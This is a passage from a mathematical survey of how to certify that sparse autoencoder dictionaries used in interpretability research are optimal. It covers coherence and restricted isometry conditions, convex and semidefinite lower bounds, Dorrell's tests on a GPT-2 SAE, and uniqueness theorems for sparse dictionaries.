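The guarantee is weaker for real dictionaries, because $\mu$ depends only on the closest pair of features. If two features have a cosine of 0.5, such as two related topics, the guarantee covers only codes that use a single feature, however well separated the other features are. No better guarantee is possible from $\mu$ alone. For example, the directions $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ have pairwise cosines of ±0.5, and the first plus the third equals the second. The second direction therefore has an exact two-feature code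 that is not the sparsest, since it can also be written with one feature.

SAEs also leave some error, and the guarantee above assumes none. The same argument still gives something if the error is small. Suppose a code with $k$ features leaves a residual no longer than $\varepsilon$. Then any of its features stronger than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-(2k-1)\mu}$$

must also appear in every other code with at most $k$ features and the same error limit, provided the denominator is positive. The number of such features is a lower bound on L0. With ten active features and the ideal coherence of 0.0154, the threshold is about $2.8\,\varepsilon$. If the ten are equally strong, all of them pass only when the code leaves less than roughly 1% of the squared length of $x$ unexplained. The GPT-2 SAE that Dorrell tested leaves 14% of the variance unexplained.

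### Stronger conditions that are hard to check

Coherence looks at pairs of columns, while the *restricted isometry property* looks at larger groups. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues define it, a dictionary has this property at order $s$, with constant $\delta$, if

$$(1-\delta)\|h\|_2^2\ \le\ \|Dh\|_2^2\ \le\ (1+\delta)\|h\|_2^2$$

for every $h$ with at most $s$ non-zero entries. If $\delta<1$ at order $2k$, two different codes with at most $k$ features each can never produce the same activation, so an exact code with $k$ features is the only one that sparse. With a smaller $\delta$, minimising L1 is guaranteed to find it. One pair with a cosine of 0.5 pushes $\delta$ up to at least 0.5 but doesn't destroy uniqueness, as it does for coherence.

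Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million concepts with 100 active at once. They estimate that about 920 suitably random dimensions are enough to recover them, if an unknown constant is set to 1. The coherence guarantee would need about 38,000 dimensions for the same task.

A dictionary $D$ has the *null space property* if, in every non-zero $h$ with $Dh=0$, any $k$ entries have a smaller total absolute value than the remaining entries. Moving from a $k$-feature code to another exact code then always raises L1, because the increase outside those $k$ features exceeds any decrease on them. An exact L1-optimal code with at most $k$ features is therefore also the sparsest, so the dual certificate, which takes little compute, would prove L0-optimality as well.

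Coherence is easy to compute but proves little, and the properties that would prove enough are infeasible to check on a given dictionary of this size. Random matrices have these properties with high probability, but a trained dictionary isn't random, and the properties are most likely to fail where its features are similar. Checking uniqueness directly for codes of 33 features means showing that every set of 66 columns is linearly independent, and a dictionary with 131,072 columns has about $10^{245}$ such sets. No efficient method is known for checking any of these properties exactly on a large matrix.

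### Letting the dictionary move a little

The two-dimensional example also shows how a certificate for fixed $D$ fails once columns can change. The optimal residual, $(0.4,0.2)$, has length 0.447. A new column pointing the same way would have an inner product of 0.447 with it, above the limit of 0.4, so $\theta$ would no longer be allowed. With that column, the optimal loss falls from 0.7 to 0.636. In a real dictionary, the number of columns is limited and all inputs share them, so turning a column to suit one input may increase the loss on others.

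Dorrell asks which dictionaries cannot be improved by any small change of this sort, again with free codes. Let $u_j^{(i)}$ be the strength of feature $j$ on input $i$ divided by its average strength over the dataset, and let $c_{kj}$ be the cosine between columns $k$ and $j$. Then at a local optimum, for every feature $k$,

$$\big(1-c_{kj}\big)_{j}\ \in\ \text{convex hull of}\ \big\{\,u^{(i)} : z_k^{(i)}=0\,\big\}.$$

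The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For a single pair of features, it is the interval between the lowest and highest values of $u_j$ among the inputs where $k$ is off, and $1-c_{kj}$ must lie in that interval. If it doesn't, adding a small multiple of one feature's activity to the other's and refitting the dictionary lowers the loss.

This condition rules out hierarchies. Suppose one feature fires on all dogs and another only on labradors. When the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is always off too, so the interval shrinks to the point 0. The condition then requires $c=1$, meaning both features point in the same direction.

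An example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose other dogs produce the activation $p$ and labradors produce $p+c$, where $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular and have length 1. With columns $p$ and $c$, a labrador's code has an L1 of 2. Turning the second column slightly towards the first, to $(c+tp)/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, still allows an exact code for a labrador, with strength $\sqrt{1+t^2}$ on the turned column and $1-t$ on $p$. Its L1 is about $2-t$ for small $t$. L1 keeps falling until $t=1$, where it is 1.41 and the "dog" feature, column $p$, is no longer active on labradors.

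If the second feature were "brown" instead, it would also fire on brown things that aren't dogs. Rebuilding $c$ alone from the turned column would require a negative amount of $p$, which the codes don't allow. So the column stays where it is, and the dictionary can keep both features.

Researchers had seen both results of this pressure in real SAEs. In *feature splitting*, a small SAE has a feature for mathematics, and a larger one replaces it with features for geometry, topology and so on. In *feature absorption*, a feature for words starting with S stays in the dictionary but doesn't fire on "short", because the feature for "short" now includes the S feature's contribution. Dorrell explains both as ways of turning a hierarchy into categories that never occur together, which the condition permits. In absorption, one of these categories is "starts with S, but isn't one of the words with its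 own feature". An optimal dictionary for this objective would split a broad concept even if the model has that concept, so splitting is not evidence that the model lacks it.

### Fourteen million pairs without a violation

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The 3,700 features active on more than 0.5% of tokens form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again without a violation. Dorrell also tested some groups of up to 100 features and found no violations.

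This is less impressive than it sounds, because the pairwise test is easy to pass. A feature active on 0.5% of tokens has an average strength of 1/200 of its typical strength when active, so a normal firing gives $u_j=200$, and the condition never requires more than 2. One token on which $j$ fires at 1% of its usual strength while $k$ is off is therefore enough, as long as both features are also off together somewhere. Only strict hierarchies fail, and one noisy token can make a hierarchy pass. The group test is harder to pass, because one set of weights has to work for all the features at once, but Dorrell's search over groups was not exhaustive.

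The test does detect some differences when the same SAE is applied to other data. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. One feature responds to foreign words inside English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On OpenWebText, ordinary grammar features fire almost only when this feature is off. On French text, it fires so often that some grammar features never fire without it, which creates a hierarchy absent from the training data.

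Applying the SAE to other layers gave 146 violating pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. Violations tend to increase with distance from layer 8, but their number is a poor measure of how bad the SAE is. At layer 10 it has only 3 violations, even though its reconstruction is worse than predicting the average activation.

Another of Dorrell's checks comes closer to the certificate for fixed $D$. At an optimum, the residual's inner product with each active feature equals $\lambda$. During this SAE's training, $\lambda$ varied with the input and had a median of 2.32. The median inner product for each feature was typically 2.38 and fell between 2.07 and 2.70 for most features, though individual tokens may be much further off. These medians suggest that the trained encoder gets the strengths of its active features about right on average. A small gap would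 also require that no inactive feature has an inner product well above $\lambda$.

### A test for sharp minima

Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that satisfies them may not even be a local optimum. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2020) gives a test that does prove local optimality, in the narrower setting where the dictionary has as many columns as dimensions and there is no reconstruction error. The code is then $D^{-1}x$, with negative entries allowed, and the objective is its average L1 norm.

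A local minimum is *sharp* if the objective rises at least in proportion to the distance from it. The function $|v|$ has a sharp minimum at 0, and $v^2$ does not. Adding a small slope, such as $0.1v$, leaves the minimum of $|v|$ at 0 but moves the minimum of $v^2$ to −0.05. The test for dictionaries uses the same idea. It adds a little noise to the columns, computes the inner products between the noisy columns, and uses them to set up one convex problem for each column. If every solution stays where it would be without the noise, the dictionary is a sharp local minimum.

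For a dictionary with $K$ columns and $n$ inputs, the amount of computation grows roughly as $nK^2$, and the experiments used up to 70 columns. With 20 columns, noise levels from 0.05 to 0.3 separated sharp from non-sharp cases very clearly in one setting, but in a harder setting only levels up to 0.1 were reliable. Wang and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the noise level.

Because of a uniqueness theorem, this local test can identify the true dictionary among all possible ones. The theorem assumes that the data are sparse random combinations of the true dictionary's elements, and that the coefficients don't cancel by coincidence. Under these assumptions and with unlimited data, the only dictionaries that can be sharp local minima are the true one and versions of it with elements reordered or signs changed.

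Even so, the true dictionary need not have the lowest L1. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. The true features are the two axes, each active with probability 0.67, and when both are active their strengths are usually almost equal in size, so the data lies mostly near the axes and the diagonals. The true dictionary is a sharp local minimum with an average L1 of about 10.75, but rotating it by 45 degrees lowers the average to about 10.59. The true dictionary is better by L0, with an average of 1.34 non-zero entries against 1.78 for the rotated one. So a dictionary can pass the test and be correct without being globally optimal for the test's objective.

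None of these results apply directly to SAEs, whose dictionaries have more columns than dimensions and don't reconstruct the data exactly. With substantial noise, the true dictionary is no longer a sharp minimum. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the curvature of the objective instead, but leave that to future work.

### The features that are missing

Small changes to active features don't show what an extra feature would do. A new feature's direction and strengths both start at zero, and both must change before it has any effect, so first-order conditions don't detect it. The same is true of a dead feature. Dorrell derives a separate test, which shows that a new or dead feature can lower the loss whenever some input's residual is longer than $\lambda$. If the feature points along that residual and is used only on that input, a small strength $a$ reduces the squared-error term by about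 $a$ times the residual's length and adds $\lambda a$ to the penalty term.

Dorrell also uses a convex reformulation of the problem to show that a local optimum with no residual longer than $\lambda$ is a global optimum, whatever the number of features. The GPT-2 SAE is far from meeting this condition. Its training settings make $\lambda$ about 3% of an input's distance from the average activation, while 14% unexplained variance implies a typical residual of about 37% of that distance. A wider dictionary could therefore achieve a lower loss. We can't tell from this test how much lower, or whether a completely different dictionary with the same 24,576 features would also do better.

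## Lower bounds that hold for every dictionary

Jointly choosing a dictionary and its codes becomes a convex problem when the number of features is unlimited. Removing the limit is a relaxation, so the optimal loss of the unlimited problem is a lower bound on the loss of every dictionary of any size.

### Stacking two dictionaries

Averaging two solutions column by column can give a bad dictionary, as the example with swapped columns showed. If the width isn't fixed, it is better to put the two dictionaries side by side and halve both codes. In that example, the combined dictionary has four columns, and each input uses two of them at strength ½. It reconstructs both inputs exactly, with an L1 of 1 as before. For any two solutions, the combined penalty is the average of the two penalties. The combined reconstruction is the average of the two reconstructions, so its squared error is at most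 the average of the two squared errors.

Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, use this idea to remove the dictionary from the problem. Let the columns of $X$ be the activations of $N$ tokens, and let $z_j$ now list the strengths of feature $j$ on all $N$ tokens. The cheapest way to produce a given reconstruction $\hat X$, using any number of features, has the penalty

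$$\Omega(\hat X)=\min_{DZ=\hat X}\ \sum_j \|d_j\|_2\,\|z_j\|_1 ,$$

and the whole problem is to minimise

$$\tfrac12\|X-\hat X\|_F^2+\lambda\,\Omega(\hat X),$$

where the first term adds up the squared errors over all tokens. (Multiplying by the column's length has the same effect as fixing that length at 1.) Stacking shows that $\Omega$ is convex, so the problem is convex in $\hat X$. Bach and colleagues prove this for codes of either sign and for other norms in place of L1 and L2, and the same argument works for non-negative codes.

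They warn that computing $\Omega$ may take exponential time, since a convex function can still be hard to evaluate. They also conjecture that some penalties need an unbounded number of columns, and note that training $D$ and $Z$ directly may still get stuck even when the problem in $\hat X$ has no local optima.

Haeffele and Vidal (2015), in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, prove that for a broad class of penalties, the optimum never needs more columns than $X$ has entries. They also prove that with more columns than that, a path that never increases the objective leads from any starting point to a global optimum. For a million tokens in 4,096 dimensions, this second result requires more than four billion columns, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will follow the path.

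Le and White (2017), in *Identifying global optimality for dictionary learning*, call a model *induced* if its penalties on the dictionary and codes amount to a convex penalty on their product $\hat X$. The best-known example puts a squared L2 penalty on both. The convex penalty is then the sum of the singular values of $\hat X$, and the solution is found by subtracting a constant from each singular value of $X$ and dropping any that turn negative. Because few other cases have an explicit formula and $\hat X$ grows with the dataset, Le and White use the convex form mainly as a sign that ordinary training should work. They conjecture that alternating minimisation from a random full-rank start finds a global optimum for every induced model, and prove that for a large subclass every local optimum is global. Their proofs need smooth penalties, which excludes L1 because it has a corner at zero.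 An SAE with far fewer features than tokens also may not be an induced model, since the convex penalty is only guaranteed to exist if the dictionary is wide enough.

### Testing one extra feature

When training ends at some $D$ and $Z$, we want to know whether any other dictionary, of any width, does better. Haeffele and Vidal show that it is enough to look for one extra feature. If the solution is still a local optimum after we add a column of zeros to $D$, with zero strength on every token, then the original solution is a global optimum of the problem with no limit on width.

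The reason is close to the proof for a fixed dictionary. Write $R=X-DZ$ for the residuals of all tokens. Adding a small amount $\epsilon$ of a feature with direction $u$ and strengths $v\ge0$ lowers the error term by about $\epsilon\,u^\top R v$ and adds $\epsilon\lambda\|u\|_2\|v\|_1$ to the penalty. So no extra feature helps if

$$u^\top R v\ \le\ \lambda\|u\|_2\|v\|_1\qquad\text{for every } u \text{ and every } v\ge0 .$$

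Now take any rival dictionary $D'$ with codes $Z'$. Applying the earlier inequality to all tokens at once shows that its cost is at least

$$\langle R,X\rangle-\tfrac12\|R\|_F^2+\sum_j\Big(\lambda\|d'_j\|_2\|z'_j\|_1-d_j'^{\top}Rz'_j\Big),$$

where $\langle R,X\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Each bracket tests one of the rival's features against $R$, and the condition makes every bracket non-negative. What remains is exactly the cost of the original solution, provided its own features have their best strengths. The rival may differ in every column, but its columns enter the bound one at a time, so no combination of them can succeed where each alone fails.

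Finding the best extra feature to add is called the *polar problem*, and its difficulty depends on the penalty. For the SAE penalty it is easy, because it reduces to Dorrell's check for residuals longer than $\lambda$. *Structured Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2017) shows that if the penalty measures both direction and strengths by L2, the answer is the largest singular value of $R$, but if it measures both by their largest entry, the problem is NP-hard. *Wave-Informed Matrix Factorization with Global Optimality Guarantees* (2021) uses a penalty chosen so that the polar problem can be solved in polynomial time.

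A solution that narrowly fails the test is still close to optimal. If the best extra feature would gain 1.1 times its penalty, and the existing features have their best strengths, the solution's objective value exceeds the global minimum by at most 10% of the penalty term at the optimum. An upper bound on the gain is enough to prove this. In *Convex relaxations of structured matrix factorizations*, Bach (2013) derives such bounds from semidefinite programmes, in some cases with a guaranteed constant factor. But if that factor is 1.5, the proved limit on the gap may be as large as half the penalty term, even for a globally optimal solution.

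A dictionary may also fail the test only because it is narrower than the best dictionary of any width. This matters a lot for SAEs, whose width the researcher chooses deliberately.

### From codes to similarities

Dorrell derives the same convex problem in a way that shows exactly where the width limit enters. For simplicity, we omit the offset $b$ and double the objective to get $\|X-DZ\|_F^2+2\lambda\sum_j\|z_j\|_1$.

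The first step is to let the columns have any length and replace $2\lambda\|z_j\|_1$ with $\lambda(\|d_j\|_2^2+\|z_j\|_1^2)$. The new penalty is at least $2\lambda\|d_j\|_2\|z_j\|_1$, with equality when $\|d_j\|_2=\|z_j\|_1$. Multiplying a column by some factor and dividing its strengths by the same factor can make these norms equal without changing the reconstruction, so the optimal cost stays the same.

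The dictionary now appears only in squared terms, and for given codes the best one has an explicit formula, $D=XZ^\top(\lambda I+ZZ^\top)^{-1}$. Substituting it and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves a problem in the codes alone:

$$\min_{Z\ge0}\ \mathrm{Tr}\big[(\lambda I+Z^\top Z)^{-1}X^\top X\big]+\mathbf 1^\top Z^\top Z\,\mathbf 1 .$$

The last term is the sum of the squared L1 norms of the strengths, which are non-negative and so add up to their L1 norm.

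The codes appear only through $Q=Z^\top Z$, a matrix with one row and one column per token. Its entry $Q_{ik}$ is the inner product of the codes of tokens $i$ and $k$, which is zero if they share no features. The first term is convex in $Q$ and the second is linear.

The matrices that non-negative codes can produce in this way are called *completely positive*. They form a convex set, again by a stacking argument. Stacking the codes behind $Q_1$ on top of those behind $Q_2$ and dividing everything by $\sqrt2$ gives codes whose similarity matrix is the average of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) uses the same fact in a theory of neural codes and shows that the set is still convex when the strengths are capped.

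Only the width is left. Stacking uses up to twice as many features, so the average may need more than the limit allows. For example, suppose there are two tokens and only one feature. The feature can fire on the first token or on the second, which gives

$$Q_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their average has ½ in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The two tokens then have non-zero codes that share no active features, so at least two features are needed. The smallest number of features that can produce $Q$ is its *cp-rank*, and the requirement that the cp-rank not exceed the width is the only non-convex part of the problem.

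An $N\times N$ completely positive matrix has cp-rank at most $N(N+1)/2$, the number of distinct entries in a symmetric $N\times N$ matrix. Bach found a bound of the same form for a more general family of factorisations. Once the dictionary's width reaches that number, the limit on cp-rank excludes no completely positive matrix, and the problem is convex. That width is 500,500 features for a thousand tokens and about $5\times10^{11}$ for a million, a setting Dorrell calls unrealistic. For an actual SAE, the convex problem gives only a lower bound.

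Dorrell notes that the convexity still holds if an SAE encoder has to compute the codes. This restriction could in principle raise the bound, but it doesn't if all activations have the same length. An encoder neuron that points along one activation then responds more strongly to it than to any other, so a suitable threshold can make the neuron fire only on that token, at any chosen strength.

### A relaxation that software can solve

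Deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so software cannot handle this set directly. But every completely positive matrix is *positive semidefinite* (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has no negative entries, and both properties are easy to check. Allowing every matrix with both properties gives a semidefinite programme. Its optimum is a lower bound on the optimum of the convex problem, and therefore on the objective value of every dictionary.

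This does let in some impossible matrices. For example, suppose five tokens form a ring, and each has similarity 1.7 with itself, 1 with its two neighbours and 0 with the other two. This matrix has both properties, but no non-negative codes produce it. Tokens with similarity 0 share no features, so each feature can fire on at most two tokens, which must be neighbours. A feature that fires on them with strengths $p$ and $q$ adds $pq$ to their similarity and $p^2+q^2 \ge 2pq$ to the sum of the diagonal. Since the five neighbouring pairs each have similarity 1, the diagonal must sum to at least 10, but here it sums to 8.5.

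For the plain SAE objective, these impossible matrices don't lower the optimum. In the solution where each token has its own feature, $Q$ is diagonal because no two tokens share a feature. If every activation is longer than $\lambda$, the derivative of the objective with respect to an off-diagonal entry $Q_{ik}$ is 1 minus the cosine between activations $i$ and $k$. This is never negative, so raising off-diagonal entries above zero doesn't help, and the relaxation forbids lowering them below zero. The diagonal entries are already at their best values. Since the problem is convex, this solution is optimal even among the impossible matrices. The relaxation is therefore exact here, but for a problem in which every token can have its own feature.

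### The cost of one feature per token

That optimum has a simple formula, which also follows directly from the triangle inequality. Go back to the objective with the factor ½. The columns have length 1, so for any dictionary and any code

$$\|Dz\|_2\le\sum_j z_j\|d_j\|_2=\|z\|_1 .$$

Write $s$ for the length of the reconstruction $Dz$. The error is at least the difference in length between $x$ and $Dz$, and the L1 is at least $s$, so the cost of this token is at least

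$$\tfrac12(\|x\|_2-s)^2+\lambda s .$$

If $\|x\|_2\ge\lambda$, this is smallest at $s=\|x\|_2-\lambda$, which gives

$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1\ \ge\ \lambda\|x\|_2-\tfrac{\lambda^2}2 .$$

For a shorter activation, the best choice is $s=0$ and the bound is $\tfrac12\|x\|_2^2$. A column pointing along $x$ achieves the bound exactly.

In terms of the fixed-dictionary certificate, the proof uses $\theta=\lambda x/\|x\|_2$. This vector has length $\lambda$, so its inner product with any column of length 1 is at most $\lambda$, which makes it a valid certificate for every dictionary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding a column along the residual reduced the loss from 0.7 to 0.636. The formula also gives 0.636, so no further column could have reduced the loss on that input.

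For an activation of length 10 with $\lambda=1$, the bound is $10-0.5=9.5$. Suppose the activation is a sum of 25 perpendicular features of equal strength, and the dictionary contains exactly those features. Each has strength 2, because $25\times2^2=100$. The best code reduces each strength to 1, so each feature contributes ½ to the error term and 1 to the penalty. The total is $25\times1.5=37.5$, which is 28 above the bound.

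More generally, when $k$ equal perpendicular features are active, the loss is $\lambda\sqrt k\,\|x\|_2-k\lambda^2/2$. For small $\lambda$, this is about $\sqrt k$ times the bound, so even an ideal dictionary with 100 features active on each token would have a loss about ten times the bound.

The bound is valid and takes almost no compute, since it needs only the length of each activation. It is weak for the same reason, because it handles each token separately and ignores the requirement that all tokens share one dictionary. Dorrell's figures for the GPT-2 SAE illustrate the weakness. If the offset is the average activation, and the loss is measured in units of an activation's squared distance from it, then with $\lambda$ at about 3% of the distance, the bound for a typical token is about 0.03. The SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so its error term is about 0.07 before any penalty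 is added. The loss is therefore at least twice the bound, and the calculation cannot separate the part due to poor training from the part that any dictionary of 24,576 features would incur.

If the offset $b$ is also free, the bound is the minimum over $b$ of the average of the same formula, with $\|x-b\|_2$ in place of $\|x\|_2$. Finding this minimum is a convex problem with one unknown per dimension. For small $\lambda$, Dorrell shows that the best $b$ is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Tokens that lie in the same direction from $b$ can share a column, and tokens within $\lambda$ of $b$ don't need one, so data along a single line needs at most two features. In a space with thousands of dimensions, few tokens are likely to lie in the same direction from $b$.

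### A good basis that fails the test

Private columns matter more because the objective doesn't always favor a small dictionary when one is good enough, as Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study features that occupy several dimensions, such as the months of the year, which the language model Mistral-7B represents in a ring.

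Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle of radius 10, $\lambda=1$, and the dictionary consists of the two axis directions. Because Dalili and Mahdavi allow strengths of either sign, these two columns can rebuild every input exactly. The best code for $(7.07,7.07)$ subtracts $\lambda$ from each coordinate, which leaves the residual $(1,1)$. A new column along the diagonal has an inner product of 1.41 with that residual, above the limit of 1, so the optimality condition fails. Adding the column reduces the objective for this input from 13.14 to 9.5.

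The theorem covers any feature of dimension $d\ge2$ whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius $t$, as long as $\lambda<t/\sqrt d$. If a dictionary consists of $d$ perpendicular directions that span the feature, adding any other direction in the same space lowers the average loss. The new direction has coordinates $c$ in that basis, and its inner product with the residual is $\lambda\|c\|_1$ on a positive share of the inputs. This is greater than $\lambda$ because $c$ has length 1 and isn't one of the basis directions, which makes $\|c\|_1$ greater than 1.

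On the circle, the two axes give an average objective value of about 11.75 per input. Adding both diagonals reduces this to just under 10, and adding more directions brings it closer to 9.5. Without a width limit, a solver that found the global optimum would return one column for every input direction. Its certificate would be correct, but most interpretability researchers would probably prefer the two axes.

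A dictionary with spare columns can end up splitting the feature without a solver. Dalili and Mahdavi show that if the spare columns start as copies of basis directions, turning one of them by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss. These results assume the best possible codes and an L1 penalty, so they don't show that a TopK SAE would split the feature in the same way.

### Making private columns expensive

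A fixed penalty for each column breaks the test for an extra feature. A new feature at tiny strength brings a tiny gain but incurs the full penalty, so every solution passes, including an empty dictionary. Haeffele and Vidal argue that the penalty has to scale in the same way as the reconstruction. Doubling a column and its strengths multiplies their product by four, so it must also multiply the penalty by four, but a fixed penalty stays the same.

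Capping the strengths keeps the problem convex but doesn't limit the width. Two copies of a column, each at half strength, give the same reconstruction and the same L1 as the original, so enough copies satisfy any cap.

Bach and colleagues had already seen that an L1 penalty leads to a dictionary that copies the data, and they propose mixing L1 with L2. The penalty on a column of length 1 becomes

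$$\sqrt{(1-\nu)\|z_j\|_1^2+\nu\|z_j\|_2^2},$$

with $\nu$ between 0 and 1. For a feature that fires on one token, L1 and L2 are equal, so the change makes no difference. For a feature that fires at equal strength on 10,000 tokens, L2 is only a hundredth of L1, and the feature becomes cheaper. The mixture rewards features that many tokens share.

A small share of L2 may not be enough to give the shared dictionary a lower penalty than private columns. In the example with 25 active features, rebuilding a token exactly takes an L1 of 50 with the shared dictionary and 10 with a private column. If each feature appears on very many tokens, the mixed penalty reduces the 50 to about $50\sqrt{1-\nu}$, which is below 10 only when $\nu$ exceeds 0.96. The penalty is then almost entirely L2 and does much less to favour sparse codes.

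The semidefinite relaxation is useful for the mixed penalty because no formula is known for that optimum. Bach and colleagues replace the sum over features with a function of a single positive semidefinite matrix, which gives a lower bound in polynomial time. This bound can certify the mixed objective but doesn't help with the plain one. L2 never exceeds L1, so the mixed optimum is also a lower bound on the plain objective, but for the same reason it can't be higher than 9.5 in the example.

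They also tested whether solving the relaxation gives better decompositions than ordinary non-convex training, using both to remove noise from small synthetic datasets. On 200 samples in 20 dimensions, each built from two of ten features, non-convex training had 45.5% less error than a method based on singular values. The relaxation had only 7% less, or 16.4% less after local optimisation starting from its solution. With 40 features and eight active at a time, non-convex training did 9.4% worse than the singular-value method, while the relaxation did 0.4% better. SAEs have very sparse codes, like the first case, and more features than dimensions, like the second, so it is hard to tell from these results which approach would work better for them.

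Dalili and Mahdavi penalise an SAE's weights instead of its codes. Their SAE groups its features into blocks, allows only a few blocks to be active on each token, and penalises the sum of the singular values of each block's weights. An L1 penalty on codes adds up over every use of a feature, so it doesn't increase when the feature's inputs are divided among several columns. Dividing them between two blocks does increase the weight penalty, because it counts each block once and the two blocks have nearly the same weights. For one feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block and a small enough penalty, they prove a lower bound that holds for every encoder and decoder. A single block spanning the feature attains this bound, and every global optimum has this form.

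This is a tight bound over all dictionaries for an SAE-like objective, but only for data with one feature at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi leave open the case of several simultaneous features. On GPT-2, their SAE had less feature absorption than the best of three standard types (8.7% versus 21.4%) and slightly worse reconstruction. They did not compute an optimality gap.

A limit on the number of active features can also give bounds that depend on the width. Suppose only one column may be active at a time, and every point on a circle must come back with an error of at most 10% of the radius. One column, used with either sign, covers four arcs of 5.7 degrees, so 15 columns are too few and 16 are enough. For a feature of dimension $d$ with $k<d$ active columns, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of columns must grow at least as fast as

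$$\Big(\frac t\varepsilon\Big)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $t$ is the radius and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, and it needs inputs that fill a whole region of the sphere. A finite set of recorded activations doesn't do that.

For recorded activations with a hard limit on width, one could split the tokens into batches and let each batch have its own dictionary of the permitted width. This is another relaxation, so the average of the batch bounds, weighted by batch size, is a valid bound for the whole dataset. This average can be tighter than the one-feature-per-token bound only if at least one batch contains more tokens than the dictionary has columns. For an SAE with 131,072 features, the similarity matrix $Q$ for such a batch would have more than 17 billion entries.

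## When a sparse dictionary is provably the only efficient one

The lower bounds in the last section hold for any set of activations, but they are loose, mainly because they don't use the limit on the number of features. Uniqueness theorems use that limit but require strong assumptions about the data. They can serve as conditional certificates. If we could verify the assumptions for a particular dictionary, the theorem would prove that no smaller dictionary represents the activations as efficiently.

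The theorem that comes closest to SAEs is by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose a dictionary $A$ with $M$ features rebuilds every activation exactly, with non-negative strengths and at most $K$ active features per input. Let $B$ be a rival that also rebuilds every activation exactly, with $m$ features and at most $k$ per input. Under two assumptions, explained below,

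$$k\ge K,\qquad\text{and if } m<M \text{ then } k\ge 2K .$$

If $m=M$ and $k=K$, then $B$ is just $A$ with its columns in a different order.

If a dictionary has 131,072 features and uses 32 per input, a dictionary with even one feature fewer would need at least 64 on some input. This bound covers only the worst case, so a smaller dictionary might need 64 features on one input in a million and still have a lower average L0, the measure SAE researchers usually report.

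### Trees, sidewalks and the factor of two

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", so that one word does the work of two. Describing a tree on its own then takes "sidewalktree" plus another new word, "nosidewalk", which cancels the sidewalk. The new vocabulary has two words, as many as "tree" and "sidewalk", and it needs both of them for a lone tree. (A lone sidewalk would take a third word, "notree", because strengths can't be negative.)

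The argument depends on some inputs containing a tree without a sidewalk. If trees and sidewalks only ever appeared together, in the same proportion, one word would be enough for both. The theorem therefore assumes *richness*, meaning that for every combination of $K$ features, the inputs that use only those features do not all fit into finitely many subspaces of dimension lower than $K$. Roughly, every combination has to occur, with strengths that vary freely.

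The other assumption, the lower half of the restricted isometry property, is that no set of $2K$ columns of $A$ and no set of $2k$ columns of $B$ is close to linearly dependent. Because the rival must also satisfy this assumption, the theorem does not rule out rivals with near-duplicate columns.

The factor of two can't be improved in general. In four dimensions, there are six directions halfway between two of the four axes. If each input uses exactly one of these directions, then $M=6$ and $K=1$. The four axes rebuild the same inputs with four columns instead of six, but use two features per input instead of one.

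### Giving every feature its own column

The harder part of the proof shows that a rival with $k<2K$ must have at least $M$ columns, because each feature of $A$ can be paired with a different column of $B$.

For any $K$ features of $A$, the rival dictionary $B$ must reconstruct every input that uses only those features, and each reconstruction uses one of finitely many sets of $k$ columns. By richness, finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover these inputs, so a single set of $k$ columns must span all $K$ features. This proves that $k\ge K$. Each feature is therefore a combination of at most $k$ columns of $B$, and restricted isometry makes that combination unique. We call the columns in it the feature's columns.

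By Hall's marriage theorem, the pairing exists if every group of features, however large, has at least as many columns as members. Any group of up to $2K$ features meets this condition because the features are linearly independent. Any group of up to $K$ features has at most $2K-1$ columns, because they all come from one set of $k$ columns.

Suppose some group doesn't, and take the smallest such group. It has more than $2K$ members. Because it is the smallest, we can link its features into a tree in which each link uses a different column, one that belongs to the features at both ends. Take a connected part of the tree with $2K$ links, and colour its $2K+1$ features black and white so that linked features have different colours. One colour has at most $K$ features, and every link has one end of that colour. These features therefore have at least $2K$ columns between them, but they can have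 at most $2K-1$, which is a contradiction. Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of the theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the full theorems. They also provide computer-checked versions in the proof language Lean.

They also prove a stronger bound for almost every choice of directions in $d$ dimensions. For a rival with $m>d$ columns,

$$k\ \ge\ 1+(d-1)\,\frac{M-m}{M}.$$

In 4,096 dimensions, a rival dictionary with 10% fewer features would need more than 410 active features per input, however few the original uses. The proof counts free parameters. Specifying the original's $M$ directions takes $M(d-1)$ numbers, while a rival with $m$ columns that builds each direction from $k$ of them has only $m(d-1)+M(k-1)$. If the second total is smaller, rivals can reproduce only a negligible share of all possible dictionaries. A trained dictionary could still belong to that share,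 because its directions are not random.

### The assumptions on a trained SAE

No trained SAE of realistic size rebuilds activations exactly. Peng and colleagues have a second theorem for dictionaries that are too small and only approximate, which they call the *recovery principle*. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which the true feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all but the $m$ most common features. A dictionary with $m$ columns then recovers every feature with

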